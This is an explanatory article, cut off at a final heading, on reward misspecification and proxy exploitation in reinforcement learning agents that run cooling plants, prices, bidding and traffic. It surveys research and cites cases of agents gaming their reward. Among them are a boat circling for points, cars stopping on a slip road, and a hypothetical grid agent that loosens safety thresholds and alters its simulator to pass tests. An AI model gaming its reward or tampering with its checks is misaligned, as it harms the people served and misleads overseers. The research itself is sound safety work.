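# Reward misspecification and proxy exploitation in reinforcement learning agents that control resources

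## What does it mean for an agent to optimise a proxy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Companies and researchers use it to set prices, order stock, bid for advertising space, dispatch taxis and run cooling plants. Somebody has to write the score as a formula, and the formula usually covers only part of what that person wants. An agent that becomes very good at raising the score may therefore do the job badly. Researchers call the gap between the formula and what the person wants reward misspecification, and they call behaviour that exploits it proxy exploitation or reward hacking.

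### The vocabulary, in a cooling plant

Large buildings are cooled with chilled water from a central plant of chillers, pumps and cooling towers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an agent control two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent received the state, about 50 sensor readings such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were running. It then chose an action, a list of 12 settings that included target temperatures and on-off switches. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. It doesn't have to be learned, so the engineers' hand-written control rules that previously ran the plants were also a policy. After each action, the agent received a reward equal to minus the electricity the plant had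 used in those five minutes.

The agent does not maximise each reward by itself, because a choice that saves power now can cost power later. It maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a unit of electricity used an hour from now counts for 89 percent of a unit used now, and one used at the same time tomorrow counts for less than 6 percent. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and cut the sum off at a fixed horizon, partly because facility managers understand a horizon more easily than a discount. Their agent predicted the energy use that would follow from each of many candidate actions and mostly chose the one with the lowest prediction. Q-learning, a widely used method, similarly learns a value for each action in each state (the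 return to expect after taking it) and prefers the action with the highest value.

The time horizon over which rewards are summed can matter as much as the rewards themselves. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a fishery whose stock regrows at a rate that depends on how many fish remain. A rule that maximised each period's profit, using the correct profit formula, took 1.5 units per period when the stock could sustain at most 1. It earned more than the optimal policy while the fish lasted, but it emptied the fishery in about fifteen periods and from then on earned about a sixth of the optimal policy's profit.

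### True reward and proxy reward

If the cooling agent's only goal were to maximise a reward equal to minus the electricity it used, the best policy would be to switch the plant off. The reward would then be zero, its maximum, and the building would be hot. Luo and colleagues kept comfort and safety in constraints outside the reward, 59 on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings. Writing these constraints took a lot of work because a facility manager could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but could not list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone in mathematical form.

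The true reward is a score for what the designer, or some other named party, wants. The proxy reward is the measurable score the agent trains on instead. Any difference between them is reward misspecification. Proxy exploitation is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, compared with another available policy, such as an earlier version of the same agent. Many misspecified rewards do no harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine faulty proxies, and the true reward did not drop with four of them.

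*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of proxy exploitation. An agent played a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. It says such mistakes happen because what people want is often hard or infeasible to capture exactly, so they use something easy to measure instead.

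An agent can produce a bad outcome because it was poorly trained rather than because it exploited its proxy. Scoring it on both the proxy and the true reward helps distinguish the two, since a badly trained agent does poorly on both. In a simulated supply chain of Rawat's, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) ended with costs of about 211 per period, against 6.6 for the optimal policy and 106 for the naive rule of ordering the average of past demand. Rawat trained and judged the agent on the same measure, cost, so there was no gap between proxy and true reward to exploit. The agent had not learned enough in 500 steps. Better training would help in this case, but it may make the outcome worse when the proxy is faulty.

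Exploits of simulator bugs are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Some agents triggered a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing. This fits the definition of exploitation, but the fault is in the simulator rather than the reward formula. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly separate agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, though they acknowledge that their categories overlap. The difference matters for a cooling plant because a trick that depends on a simulator error stops working on a real chiller, while one that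 depends on the reward formula keeps working.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the cooling agent trains with a correct reward during a summer when people come to work every weekday. It may learn to cool the building on weekdays rather than when people are present, and it would then cool an empty building on the first public holiday. Its score on the correct reward would also be low, but only in conditions that training didn't cover. More varied training might help, but rewriting the reward formula would not.

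### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds, and published designs for building controllers offer a candidate for each.

Misweighting means that the proxy contains the right goals in the wrong proportions. Many building studies use a reward of this form:

reward = −ω · λ₁ · (power) − (1 − ω) · λ₂ · (degrees outside the comfort range)

The weight ω sets the relative importance of energy and comfort, while λ₁ and λ₂ bring watts and degrees to a common scale. Together they make one degree outside the permitted range lower the reward as much as (1 − ω)λ₂ / ωλ₁ watts. Setting ω to 0.5 is therefore neutral only if the two scaling constants are. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) used that setting in a simulated data centre. One learning algorithm earned more reward than the hand-written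 controller in all three climates tested, by saving power and letting temperatures stray outside the range more. Whether this is a fault depends on the operator. According to the study, a more cautious controller may suit a building whose temperature must stay within limits for safety. For such a building, the even split is a misweighting. A larger weight on comfort generally reduced the violations, with the largest drop between weights of 25 and 50 percent, and generally increased power use.

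A proxy can also measure the wrong concept, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification. In their example, a city could define congestion as long commutes or as low average speed, two measures that sound alike but can diverge. The same problem can arise when measuring comfort in buildings. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) penalises every degree by which a room falls below 20 °C or rises above 26 °C. A richer index, the Predicted Mean Vote, also includes humidity and air movement, but the testbed lacked the sensors for it. An uncomfortably humid room at 25.9 °C therefore incurs no penalty, and because drying air takes energy, an agent could in principle save power by letting humidity rise.

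A proxy's scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing in too few places or at too few times. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speed only on its highways, which may push congestion onto local streets. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) penalises discomfort only when the building is occupied and the predicted share of dissatisfied people exceeds 20 percent. This is sensible for an office, because there is no one to feel discomfort when it is empty. In a building that also holds medicines or musical instruments, the same formula would ignore their storage conditions at night.

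These kinds overlap. Pan and colleagues class an epidemic reward that ignores political cost as a wrong concept, but it could also be called a misweighting that gives political cost a weight of zero. The classification is most useful as a checklist for designers, who can ask whether the reward's weights are right, whether its measure matches the intended concept, and whether it covers every place and time that matters.

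### What is different about controlling resources

In the boat race, a reward for crossing the finish line would have removed most of the problem, but a building has no such event to reward. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) points out that energy use, comfort and equipment faults all respond to the temperature setpoint and the rule that tracks it. A designer cannot adjust one without affecting the others, so the designer has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

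Some of the harm also falls on people and systems that the reward leaves out. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a smart thermostat. As it adapts, other appliances may draw more electricity because the house is warmer, and the occupants may change how they dress and behave. Those changes alter the temperatures that the thermostat measures, creating a feedback loop that the designer's model does not include. Lambert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback and regard it as hard to predict by definition. The outside party is easier to identify in online advertising, where Rawat describes bidding agents that belong to the platform and spend the advertisers' money.

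An agent's actions affect what data it will have next. How often a policy brings about each state is called its state visitation. The old controllers in the two cooling plants had repeated many of the same settings for months, and models that Luo and colleagues trained on those records often predicted energy use from the state alone, without using the actions. In Rawat's simulated market, shoppers grew used to discounts and bought less readily without them, and the best policy was to offer none. A log of randomly chosen discounts contained almost no information about the market this policy would create, since 75 percent of the states the policy visited were more extreme than 99 percent of the states in the log.

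Other agents also adapt in response to what an agent does. Rawat reports two live tests of a bidding agent at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. With ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, purchases per unit of cost rose by 35 percent over the existing system. Among a thousand competing advertisers, the same design gained 6 percent, and a version that also rewarded each agent for the advertisers' combined result gained 13 percent. The 35 and 6 percent gains involved different advertisers, so competition may not explain the whole difference between them, but the 6 and 13 percent gains came in the same crowded auction.

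### Whose goal is the true one?

So far we have treated the true reward as whatever the designer wants, which is often too simple. Pan and colleagues simulated an agent that gives insulin to a diabetic patient, with a medical measure of risk as its reward. Agents with larger neural networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A doctor looking only at the risk of a dangerous episode would think the agent was doing what it should. But for a patient who can barely afford insulin, the true reward may be expected cost, which the agent made worse.

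Prices raise the same problem on a larger scale. When the online marketplace Tmall let agents set real prices, it rewarded them with revenue per visitor, because swings in traffic made plain revenue too noisy a signal. Revenue per visitor can diverge from the seller's profit, for example because it ignores what the goods cost. Profit can in turn diverge from what the public wants from a market. Rawat cites experiments in which separate pricing algorithms sustained supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above those that rivals would set in a one-shot competitive equilibrium. If the reward was profit, these agents did not exploit a proxy from the seller's point of view, because profit was what the seller wanted. From the point of view of buyers or a competition authority, profit was a proxy for a well-working market, and the agents raised it by making the market work less well.

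A charge of proxy exploitation can be checked only if the party is specified. The choice of party determines which score to compute, but whether that score fell is a matter of fact, so picking a suitable party is not enough to establish exploitation. The choice also affects the remedy, because a seller has every reason to repair a formula that reduces its profit and none to repair one that costs only its customers money.

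### Where such agents run

Rawat's survey uses a strict definition of deployment, and most of the confirmed cases come from a few very large technology companies. The table lists some of these cases alongside fields where the evidence is weaker.

| Field | What the agent sets | Reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail prices (Tmall) | Daily price of each product | Revenue or profit per visitor | Live, thousands of products |
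| Hotel rooms (China Lodging Group) | Average discount | Booking payments, net of cancellations | Live pilot in five hotels, then adopted |
| Ride-hailing (DiDi) | Value of a driver's location, used in matching | Driver income | Live, several cities |
| Advertising (Meta) | Parameters of a bidding rule | Value of auctions won | Live, about 50 billion ad impressions per test |
| Stock ordering (Alibaba) | Order quantities | Fewer stockouts, less idle stock | Live, over a million product-warehouse pairs |
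| Building cooling | Plant settings | Minus energy used | Live trials at two sites |
| Share trading | Timing of sales | Sale proceeds | Historical data only |
| Traffic, epidemic policy | Vehicle acceleration, level of restrictions | Various proxies | Simulators, in the work of Pan and colleagues |

Rawat found no confirmed deployment in macroeconomic policy or healthcare. Where agents do run live, they usually control one narrow part of a system that otherwise works as before, which limits the damage a faulty reward can do. The measured gains from live agents are modest, in most cases from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while gains in simulations and historical tests range from tens of percent to more than a hundred.

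The live results are weaker evidence about exploitation than their scale suggests, because companies tend to judge an agent by a measure close to the one it trained on. YouTube assessed its learned recommender mainly by watch time, which rose by 0.85 percent while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 percent. Neither figure shows whether viewers were better off. In a simulator, the researcher writes both the proxy and the true reward and can compute them at every step. Pan and colleagues warn that in applications such as traffic control, the true reward may be observed only occasionally or never.

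## When does maximising a proxy damage the real goal?

Designers who can seldom observe the true reward need to judge a proxy before the agent runs, and several mathematical models are meant to help. Broadly, they show that a proxy becomes harmful when the agent can keep raising its score for long enough by giving up something the score ignores. Some also show that almost every imperfect proxy ranks some bad policy above a better one, but this does not mean that an agent will find the bad policy.

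### Leaving something out with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy includes only some of them. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. The person's utility U, which serves as the true reward, rises with every attribute. The function C, which measures the resources a state uses, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The agent changes the state gradually, raising its proxy towards the highest value that the resources allow.

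Suppose a manager has 12 staff-hours a day to split among a phone line, a service counter and home visits. Utility is the sum of the logarithms of the three amounts, so increasing any service from one hour to two adds as much utility as increasing it from four to eight. The proxy counts only the phone line and the counter. At the start, home visits get eight hours.

| Hours (phone, counter, visits) | Proxy | Utility |
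|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 3.58 | No lower bound |

Until the hours are split evenly, the agent does what the manager wants, because home visits started with more than an even share. After that, each hour moved away from home visits loses more utility there than it adds elsewhere, but the proxy keeps rising. With one hour left for visits, utility is already lower than at the start. Taking that last hour adds only 0.17 to the proxy, while utility falls without limit.

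The agent moves hours from home visits to the phones until no visiting time is left, because an hour on the phones raises the proxy score and an hour of visits does not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the state converges under the agent's changes, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may be harmless if that minimum is acceptable, so the main theorem guarantees serious damage only under two conditions. First, for any chosen level of utility, however low, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below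 the chosen level, whichever attributes the designer included and whatever route the agent takes, but this is not guaranteed without compactness.

Diminishing returns and rising costs are the usual reasons for the set to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine them in a quantity they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

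In the staffing example, the sensitivity of a service is 1 divided by its hours. When utility and cost are sums over the attributes and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number, the set is compact if each sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as its attribute grows.

Small changes to the example show how much these conditions matter. If a contract guarantees two hours of home visits a day, the proxy's maximum is (5, 5, 2), with a utility of 3.91. This is worse than the even split but better than the start, so the manager still gains from an agent that ignores home visits. If every hour is worth the same wherever it goes, utility is 12 at every split and the agent does no harm. If an hour of home visits is always worth three times an hour of anything else, utility falls with every hour moved, from 28 down to 12. The pattern of improvement followed by damage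 therefore depends on diminishing returns. Few real services have constant returns over their whole range, but an agent that is only allowed to adjust a price or a temperature slightly might never leave a range where returns are nearly constant.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Rewarding only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 for each and nothing for the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the platform started with high diversity and well-being, and utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of attributes they rewarded. The limit on the squares keeps this loss finite, so the outcome is milder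 than in the theorem.

### Freezing the rest, or revising the proxy

One repair is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it does include, any gain in proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But the agent then cannot correct a bad starting point. In the staffing example, home visits would keep their eight hours, and the other four are already split in the best way, so the agent would do no harm but would miss the 0.69 of utility that an even split would add. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that the repair is difficult in practice, because the agent has to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. A designer who could list all of them would have had less trouble writing the reward.

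Their other repair is to let the person replace the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review. The safest response to such an agent is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from omitted attributes only what it uses to increase the included ones. The person should then reward whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, so that near the current state, any increase in the proxy also increases utility.

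At (2, 2, 8) the sensitivities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8, so the phone line and the counter are the right things to reward. This stays true until (4, 4, 4), where all three sensitivities are equal and the manager should stop the agent. The guarantee holds only if the agent moves slowly relative to how often its results are reviewed. A cooling agent that acts every five minutes could go well past the safe neighbourhood if its owner checks the results once a month.

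Combining the two repairs gives the strongest result. At each review, the person rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes the others. From (2, 2, 8), the agent might first balance the phone line against home visits and reach (5, 2, 5), with a utility of 3.91. Balancing the counter against the phone line then gives (3.5, 3.5, 5) and a utility of 4.11. Further rounds approach the even split, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure converges to the best possible state if utility is concave and the resource function is convex. But the person must know the sensitivities at every step. That may be realistic for staff-hours, while for something like community well-being it's close to the problem that made the proxy incomplete.

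### Proxies that could never mislead

Is there a proxy so good that no review is necessary? In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable: an agent that moves to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy can overlook some differences as long as it never reverses a ranking. The definition makes no assumption about how the agent trains or which policies it will try.

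Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because the unrewarded kitchen can at most cancel out one extra rewarded room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Giving every room the same weight can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

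In these examples, the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is no longer safe and becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true reward.

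The general reason is that return is linear in state visitation:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

A policy's return is the sum of F(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. Because action probabilities can vary continuously, the stochastic policies fill a solid region. Policies with the same proxy return lie on a flat sheet through this region, and policies with the same true return lie on another. If the two sets of sheets are not parallel, any policy inside the region can be changed slightly in a way that raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

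Some change of policy will raise the proxy return and lower the true return unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training. Skalse and colleagues prove this result for the set of all stochastic policies in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are almost optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains a full-dimensional part of the space of achievable state-action visit frequencies.

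A finite list of policies is different because it leaves gaps between the policies, so the designer can adjust the proxy slightly without reversing how it ranks any pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list with at least two different visitation patterns has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The list can be all the deterministic policies in a finite problem.

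The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but it has limited practical use because checking whether a particular proxy qualifies requires knowing the true ranking of the policies. A retailer choosing among five approved pricing rules could measure the true result of each and would not need a proxy. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, too many to test one by one in a live business.

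Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, even if an agent would be unlikely to find that policy. Their example is a dishwashing agent that could in principle have solved climate change. The definition also counts reversals in which the true return barely falls. Definitions based on how well proxy and true reward correlate under a reference policy are less demanding. Still, the theorem is a reason not to treat a plausible reward formula as a safety guarantee, and Skalse and colleagues recommend validating the learned policy before deployment.

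### Why the true return rises before it falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain it with the same picture of policies as points in a region, and add the path that training takes through that region. The region has flat walls, and its sharp corners are deterministic policies. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which their return rises fastest. The angle between these directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and at an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

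Suppose the proxy is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2, so their gradients are about 72 degrees apart. Training starts at (1, 1), x can't exceed 3, and y can't exceed 7. Training first increases x and y equally, because that raises the proxy fastest. By (3, 3), the proxy has risen from 2 to 6 and the true reward from 0.5 to 1.5. Since x can't grow any more, training then raises y alone. By (3, 7), the proxy has reached 10, but the true reward has fallen to −0.5.

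If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees and training starts away from the walls, the first stretch always improves the true return. A wall then forces a change of direction. The true return can start to fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the example, that second angle is 45 degrees. If the true reward were x + y/2, only 18 degrees from the proxy, training along the wall would have kept raising the true return. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each new stretch yields less proxy return per unit of change in visitation than the one before. The path meets each successive wall more squarely, so a fall becomes more likely the longer training continues. Their proof concerns steepest ascent, which always takes the direction of fastest improvement, and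 they expect most training algorithms to follow it roughly.

To find out how often optimising a proxy more strongly eventually lowers the true return, researchers generated small simulated problems: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments of up to 512 states with random transitions. For each problem they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and built a series of ten proxies that moved step by step towards the other. They then trained policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best possible for the proxy. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases.

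True return fell further when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, and it fell later when the two were close. The falls were slightly smaller for agents that discounted the future heavily. The number of states made no clear difference, which is some reason to expect the effect in larger problems too. Most falls were probably small, though. In a follow-up that varied only the number of states, the fitted average fall was under 3 percent of the difference between the worst and best possible true returns.

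The 19.3 percent figure is for rewards drawn at random, which is not how companies write them, and Pan and colleagues made their nine proxies faulty on purpose. Neither result shows how often a careful designer's proxy would fail, but both suggest that harmful misspecification is not rare.

### Stopping before the fall

If the damage comes late in training, one could stop early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to do so that doesn't require observing the true reward. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops before the first step for which

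(gain in proxy return) ÷ (change in visitation) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

The length is measured after removing any part of the reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. While the ratio stays above the threshold, no true reward within the angle θ can be falling. Once the ratio drops below the threshold, the next step would reduce at least one of those rewards.

In the two-coordinate example, the proxy vector has length 1.41, and an angle of 72 degrees gives a threshold of 1.34. Along the first stretch, the proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of change, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Along the wall it rises by 1, which is below the threshold, so training stops at (3, 3), the best point on the path for the true reward. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 30 degrees would have set the threshold at 0.71 and let training continue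 until the true reward fell to −0.5.

With the correct angle, the rule prevented the fall in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. It also gave up a lot of true reward, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. If the true reward in the example were x + y/2 and the designer still allowed for an angle of 72 degrees, stopping at (3, 3) would give 4.5 when 6.5 was available. The average losses varied greatly between types of problem.

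| Type of problem | Mean true reward lost (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44 | 44 |
| Grid with a safe path | 41 | 36 |
| Plain grid | 29 | 21 |
| Tree | 20 | 10 |
| Random transitions | 10 | 0.1 |

These figures are for one of the two ways of varying optimisation pressure, and the other gave similar results. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Early stopping increased the true reward by as much as 62 percent in some cases and lost almost all of it in others. The early-stopping rule makes most sense where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement, perhaps in controlling a hospital's ventilation but not in choosing which advert to show.

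The stopping rule also needs information that may be hard to get. Expert judgements of the true reward could help to estimate θ, but if the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. Visit frequencies are also hard to estimate in a large system. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a version that requests a better proxy, instead of stopping, whenever the current one becomes too ambiguous. They prove that this version reaches the best policy for the true reward if the proxies it receives become accurate enough. It resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular reviews, except that a calculation determines when a review is due.

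### How much the worst cases tell us

Several of these results are about what could happen, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take that approach further in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They ask how accurate an agent's values must be to rule out catastrophe, which they define as unlimited optimisation leading to the worst possible state. They find that one wrongly valued state is enough for catastrophe in a world with a finite number of states, none of them perfect in human eyes. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and an agent could agree with people on all but one and still choose the crash.

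Cross and colleagues also report Neth's objection that the attribute model considers only proxies that leave attributes out entirely, while a proxy might include every attribute in a simplified form. They show that even a proxy that includes every attribute in this way can be catastrophic under certain conditions.

But the railway example puts the error where it does the most damage. Suppose instead that the agent assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to one of the four settings, chosen at random. The best setting is worth 0.9, so the agent would rank the crash first only if the crash is the misjudged setting and its assigned value exceeds 0.9, which happens in one case out of 40. Random errors matter more in a larger world, because the agent has more of them to choose from. If ten settings out of a thousand have random values and the best correctly valued setting is worth 0.9, there is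 a 65 percent chance that at least one error exceeds it. The agent would then pick a setting because it was misjudged, but people would get an ordinary setting, not necessarily the worst one.

The size of the possible errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between goal and measure as a random quantity. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often the gap takes extreme values, and a long-tailed distribution makes harm more likely. An energy meter that is always a few percent out would mislead an agent only slightly, but one that occasionally sticks at zero is more dangerous, because an agent looking for the lowest reading will tend to find the moments when it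 sticks.

The harm from maximising a proxy can depend on how the proxy's errors are related to the goal, as well as on how heavy their tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In this case, optimising the proxy drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Designers may therefore find it useful to ask whether the proxy is most wrong in the situations where things go badly.

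All the strongest negative results rely on an agent that optimises without limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They calculate a minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to be safe. This minimum grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and as it becomes less likely that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Many outages come from protective shutdowns, so a capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds and then alter the simulator to pass the tests.

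The minimum depends heavily on the numbers. If performance must reach 0.5 to count as safe, optimising an unrelated reward would yield about 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome can be reached only one time in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is astronomically larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but in a building, learning that 14 °C is too cold reveals a good deal about 13 °C. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

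Under the same general model, limited optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that raises its proxy but is penalised, in proportion to KL divergence, for moving away from a set of uninformed but harmless policies. If some of these policies are better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation that beat the harmless starting point. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it fits the staffing example, where the incomplete proxy was a good guide for the first four hours moved. Designers can't use the theorem to find the right level for a given proxy, and if they can't see the true reward, they have no direct way to notice when the agent has passed that level.

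## Do more capable agents exploit a proxy more?

If a proxy causes harm only when an agent optimizes it strongly enough, a more capable agent should do more harm with the same proxy. Pan and colleagues tested this prediction in 2022 and found that the true reward fell with larger neural networks for five of their nine faulty proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly. Newer results on programming agents are more mixed, and suggest that the effect of capability depends on whether an agent can score as well on the proxy by doing the task honestly as by cheating.

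### Nine proxies in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It receives only the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. One road layout has a slip road joining a motorway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one.

The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, which has five settings. Every five minutes, the insulin agent chooses a dose based on a diabetic patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the last four hours. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river, using only the screen image.

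Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on a true reward, which the researchers had also written. They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and varied it by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change? |
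|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
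| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

A phase transition is a sudden change in learned behaviour as capability grows, with a sharp fall in true reward. Three of the four phase transitions occurred in the traffic simulator, so there is little evidence about how common they are elsewhere.

### How larger networks stopped the merging cars

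The clearest phase transition occurred in the traffic task, where a car joins a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one controlled car is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 28. If it stops on the slip road, the other 20 cars continue at 30 and the average is 28.6 even with the stationary car included, so stopping scores higher on the proxy.

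When the car stops instead of merging, each of the 20 motorway drivers saves about seven seconds over a three-kilometre trip. But once the car has waited two and a half minutes, the average commute is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps getting longer. Stopping raises the average speed only because the cars on the motorway so outnumber the stationary one. One stationary car among 21 lowers the average by 1.4 metres per second, but one among six would lower it by 5, far more than merging does.

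In the experiments, agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer.

Merging and stopping are separate strategies with little in between, which may be why the change was abrupt. A trial with a small network could therefore have falsely reassured the designer, because the cars would have merged normally. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking.

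### Early restrictions, costly insulin and a harmless mistake

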